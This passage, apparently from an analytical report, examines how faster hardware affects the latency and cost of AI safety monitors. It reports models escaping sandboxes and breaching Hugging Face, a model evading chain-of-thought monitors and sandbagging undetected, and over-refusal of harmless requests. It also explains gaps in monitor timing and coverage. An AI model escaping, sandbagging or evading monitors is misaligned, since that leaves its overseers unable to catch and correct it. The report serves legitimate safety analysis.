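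SeDA's encryption also needs more scrutiny. Encrypting a 64-byte block normally takes four separate random-looking keys, called pads, and an earlier design produced them with four encryption circuits. SeDA uses one circuit and derives the other pads by combining its output with the circuit's internal keys. As a result, the difference between two pads is the same in every block. An attacker who knew the contents of one block, perhaps because the guard is an open model with published weights, could calculate this difference and use it to attack other blocks. The low slowdown comes from the combined check values, so a designer could keep those and use ordinary encryption circuits, which take up more chip space.

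How much a guard slows down would depend on how much it writes. The SGX scheme with 64-byte blocks increased memory traffic by 30% on the server chip. On an H100, the same increase would raise the time an 8-billion-parameter guard takes to write each token from 4.8 to 6.2 milliseconds, so a 100-token rationale would take about 0.14 seconds longer. A guard that reads 1,000 tokens and writes only one would barely slow down, because the chip can fetch the extra data during the 16 milliseconds of arithmetic. SeDA increased traffic by only 0.12%, which would be negligible for either guard.

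Check values would also expose the flipped bits that BARE-AI tries to detect, and more reliably, because a check value reveals practically any change to the weights. With one value per layer, the chip can't detect a change until it has read the whole layer, but this is early enough for a guard, which produces its verdict only after the last layer.

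## Delays and costs that faster hardware leaves in place

A dedicated chip or a DPU can speed up a check, but the user also waits for the served model, the agent's tools and the network. The total wait therefore shrinks by a much smaller factor than the check time does. Monitoring also has costs that don't depend on computing speed, such as the staff time spent reading alerts.

### Amdahl's law for one agent step

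Amdahl's law gives the gain when only part of a task gets faster. It goes back to an argument that the computer designer Gene Amdahl made in 1967. If a part takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Even if s is infinite, the overall speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f).

In a hypothetical agent step of 6.1 seconds, the served model generates text for 4.0 seconds, a tool runs for 1.5, and a blocking guard takes 0.6. Network and queueing delays account for 0.05 seconds of the guard's time. This delay is assumed to be fixed, although a faster chip would probably shorten the queue a little. A faster guard chip can therefore speed up only the remaining 0.55 seconds, or 9% of the step.

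| What gets faster | Generation | Tool | Guard | Total | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 6.1 s | 10% |
| Guard, tenfold | 4.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.105 s | 5.6 s | 2% |
| Guard, infinitely | 4.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.05 s | 5.55 s | 1% |
| Served model, tenfold | 0.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 2.5 s | 24% |
| Both, tenfold | 0.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.105 s | 2.0 s | 5% |

A guard that runs ten times faster shortens the step by 8%. Better chips would add little after that, because even an infinitely fast guard would shorten the step by only 9%.

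Speeding up the guard cuts the wait by a larger percentage if the operator has already sped up the served model. The guard then accounts for 24% of the wait, and making it ten times faster cuts the step from 2.5 seconds to 2.0, or by 20%. The saving is half a second in both cases, but users are more likely to notice it in a short step.

If both models run ten times faster, the tool takes up three quarters of the step's remaining time, because better accelerators don't make a test suite or a web request finish sooner. Even with infinitely fast chips, the step would still take 1.55 seconds.

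The time that a faster guard could save varies among the agents measured. In *StepGuard*, the guard took about 7% of the total time, so running it on a faster chip could save no more than that. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, the guard took 1.57 of the 5.32 seconds per step, so an instant verdict would save almost 30%.

### When the guard and the served model speed up together

A guard model's share of computation, unlike its share of waiting time, stays the same on faster hardware. An 8-billion-parameter guard adds about 11% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter served model on any chip. If new accelerators halve the price of an operation, the cost of running each model halves, and the guard still adds about 11%.

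Faster hardware still saves money. If it halved the cost of computation, a service that spends $10 million a year on its served model and $1.1 million on the guard would spend $5 million and $0.55 million. If lower prices then doubled the service's traffic, spending on the guard would return to $1.1 million.

To reduce the 11%, the operator has to cut the number of operations, for example with a probe or a cascade, or find hardware that speeds up the guard more than the model it monitors.

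### Output produced before a verdict

A streaming check that doesn't hold back the text always lags a little behind it. The number of tokens that reach the user before the verdict is

tokens = generation speed × delay

During a half-second monitoring delay, a model that generates 100 tokens per second produces 50 more tokens, or two or three sentences. At 5,000 tokens per second, it produces 2,500, enough for a complete set of instructions. OpenAI's Jalapeño would produce about 730 at its top speed for one user.

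If a model generates 5,000 tokens per second, the whole check would have to finish within 10 milliseconds to let through only 50 tokens. The 0.05 seconds of network and queueing delay in the agent example would alone let through 250. A guard for a very fast model therefore has to run close to it, however fast the guard's own chip is.

The operator can instead hold the text until the monitor's verdict arrives. A 1,000-token reply takes ten seconds to generate at 100 tokens per second, so waiting another half second for the verdict adds 5%. At 5,000 tokens per second, the reply takes 0.2 seconds, and the same delay raises the user's total wait to 0.7 seconds, 3.5 times as long as generation alone.

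OpenAI uses both approaches for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its most capable public model. Activation probes check for signs that the model is about to write something harmful in higher-risk uses, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If they find any, the system pauses the stream while a second check determines whether to block the text. Most users never experience this pause, and a faster chip would shorten it for the others.

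OpenAI's asynchronous monitor for misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. It can pause or end the conversation if it finds something serious, but the system card warns that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. With a 30-second delay, the agent in the example would take about five more steps, or 15 if both models ran ten times faster.

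### Waiting for a person

People take much longer than this to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking skills escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed in late May that models were getting onto the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A faster monitor would have made no difference to the June alert, which came before the breach but didn't stop the evaluation.

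OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes time limits the company has since set. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors find something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An agent that takes 6.1 seconds per step could complete about 590 steps in that hour. If both models ran ten times faster, it could complete about 1,800.

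The response can be much quicker. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, in September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. In 18 minutes, a model could still take about 180 steps at the slower speed and 540 at the faster one.

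It's unclear how much of the 15 minutes was computation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says that for frontier training runs and internal coding agents, the main check runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A faster chip doesn't make the next scheduled check happen sooner, but if it also makes checks cheaper, the operator can afford to run them more often.

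People's time is expensive too, and the amount needed depends heavily on the operator's alert threshold. In a simulation for the system card, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The monitor rated 34 of the new turns at severity 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, and none at 4. It rated 13.6%, or about 7,400, at severity 1 or 2. If a person needed 15 minutes per case, reviewing the severity 3 cases would take less than nine hours, and reviewing those at severity 1 or 2 would take about 1,850 hours.

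OpenAI therefore runs several automated stages before human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. NDTV Profit reports that the investigative agent can reconstruct the sequence of events from the available transcripts and run code to examine the evidence. Cheaper computation can save staff time if the automated investigators reliably dismiss false alarms.

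An operator can also let software act without waiting for a person, as NVIDIA's automatic quarantine does. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company is working on a way to end evaluations when staff don't answer a page quickly. This limits the damage from a slow response but makes false alarms more disruptive. In some of OpenAI's products, users can review what the agent did and resume it after an automatic stop. But conversations through the API, the interface for developers, can't be resumed after the monitor stops them, so a mistaken stop may waste hours of work.

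### Evidence that arrives late

Some harm shows up only across a sequence of messages or actions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of an agent that installs a software package, looks up a password and then contacts an outside server. Each action looks ordinary on its own, so a guard can't recognise the breach after the first one, whatever chip it runs on. A guard that checks every action beforehand can still block the third, but by then the agent has the password.

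Conversations have the same problem. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. The company also expects attackers to split a harmful project into permissible steps and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products.

A monitor for such cases has to keep more history and connect the related parts. Faster hardware helps it reread long histories, but the monitor may still lack the information it needs to connect them. For example, some requests to OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks each of these requests and can send an alert, but it can't combine them into one history or automatically pause the conversation.

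Speeding up the served model makes both the evidence and the next harmful action come sooner, so the operator gains no extra time to respond.

### Harmless requests blocked

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's safeguards on requests that the system should refuse and harmless ones that it should allow. With GPT-6 Astra, the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Out of 10,000 harmless requests like those in the test, the system would refuse 470 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 100 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

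These rates are far above the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's cascade refused, but most real traffic is unrelated to dangerous biology. SecureBio also counted replies that weren't refusals but didn't answer the question. Some of the increase may come from the served model rather than the monitors. In OpenAI's own tests of each model alone, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts and Sol 1.1%.

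Faster hardware can reduce this cost if the operator uses the saved time for a more careful second check, as in Claude Code's auto mode. But a more careful check doesn't help when the text lacks the information needed to judge the request. For example, a security team may ask for a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) to prove that a flaw is serious, and a criminal could send exactly the same request.

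OpenAI handles this by checking who is asking. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the test tasks that involved writing such an exploit. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Most of the difference therefore comes from what OpenAI permits each group to do. Sorting users requires applications, identity checks and stricter account security. Defenders who haven't gone through this process lose a useful tool, even if the guard correctly identifies what they are asking for.

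### Behaviour the monitor cannot recognise

Many monitors for agents rely on the served model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs. This works only as long as the reasoning contains signs of what the model is doing.

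OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

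According to the system card, merely telling Astra about a monitor that reads its reasoning can make it write down much less of that reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, which leaves a monitor only its actions to check, it still completed many tasks that earlier models couldn't do without written reasoning. The card cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of tasks models can do this way, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold.

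Monitoring an agent's actions is often enough to catch destructive ones, because a deleted database is suspicious whatever the model was thinking. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect. If an agent does poor work on a safety experiment, its actions may look the same whether it failed on purpose or wasn't capable of better, and a faster monitor would be no better at telling the difference. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, quotes OpenAI's assessment that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

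This may be less worrying than it seems, because the evasion happened mostly when OpenAI told the model to evade, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. Longer tasks that require written reasoning should therefore remain easier to monitor. OpenAI also argues that Astra is better aligned than Sol, since it received about half as many serious flags in the Codex simulation. But OpenAI's monitor raised those flags, so part of the drop could be due to behaviour the monitor missed.

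Two indirect and imperfect measures reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) together suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The measures are how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training tend to do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and so can training on text from other models.

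More computation can recover some of the loss. The 2025 research found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run. It also found that a weak monitor catches more if it thinks for longer. Cheaper hardware would make both more affordable. Neither helps much if the model leaves no trace in its text. OpenAI is looking into methods that read activations instead, but says it doesn't know whether its efforts will succeed.

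### What operators do with the savings

Cheaper checks don't necessarily reduce the total bill, because an operator may spend the savings on larger monitors or on checking more traffic. The best public evidence is OpenAI's recent decisions, which show the company spending more.

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and frontier training runs. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, and for everything Astra did with tools inside the company. OpenAI eventually aims to monitor all workloads in which a model has access to tools, according to the technical report. In September, it extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, which it said took significant compute.

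In August, OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that this figure is for internal research, that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers, and that it hasn't said what share of its total compute it monitors. The company-wide overhead is therefore unknown. Chief executive Sam Altman said in an interview, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

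The 20% is far more than the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimates for its cascade, although OpenAI's system also begins with activation probes. The tasks differ a lot. Anthropic's cascade looks for help with a few kinds of weapons, while OpenAI's monitors run whole investigations to look for many kinds of misbehaviour by agents. In the design that OpenAI described in October, frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic also skip the probes, which are too sensitive for them. This traffic goes straight to the reviewer model, so its escalation rate in the cascade formula is 100%.

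OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared, which gives it a chance to catch what the probes miss. If an agent misbehaves in 50 separate pieces of activity and the probes clear all of them, the reviewer has a 92% chance of seeing at least one, assuming that OpenAI samples each piece independently. If Anthropic sampled cleared traffic at the same rate, the share of traffic reaching its guard would rise from 5.5% to about 10.2%, and the cost of the cascade would almost double.

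A serious incident and a more dangerous model prompted OpenAI to expand its monitoring, which hadn't become cheaper, so its spending doesn't prove that savings lead to more monitoring. The expansion does show that even a company with very large amounts of computing power had left many risky workloads unmonitored, and savings could pay to monitor such workloads. Anthropic, by contrast, got a better monitor and kept most of the savings, because its cascade uses a larger guard than before but far less computation in total.

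Cheaper monitoring can be worthwhile even if an operator spends all the savings on more monitoring. Suppose a company monitors half of its inference at an overhead of 20%, which comes to 10% of its total inference compute. If a new chip halved the cost of monitoring, the company could either reduce this to 5% or keep it at 10% and monitor all of its inference, which would save no money but would cover every agent.

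The value of this depends on what happens in the unmonitored half. The models that broke into Hugging Face ran without the kind of monitoring OpenAI now requires. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. The test was favourable because OpenAI built the system knowing about the incident. The September escape is better evidence because it was a new event and the monitors caught it during the training run.

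Wider coverage increases the costs that faster chips can't reduce. If a company goes from monitoring half of its AI systems' activity to monitoring all of it, and the new half produces serious flags at the same rate as the first, the company gets twice as many serious flags. It then needs about twice as many hours of human review, unless its automated investigators get better at dismissing false alarms.
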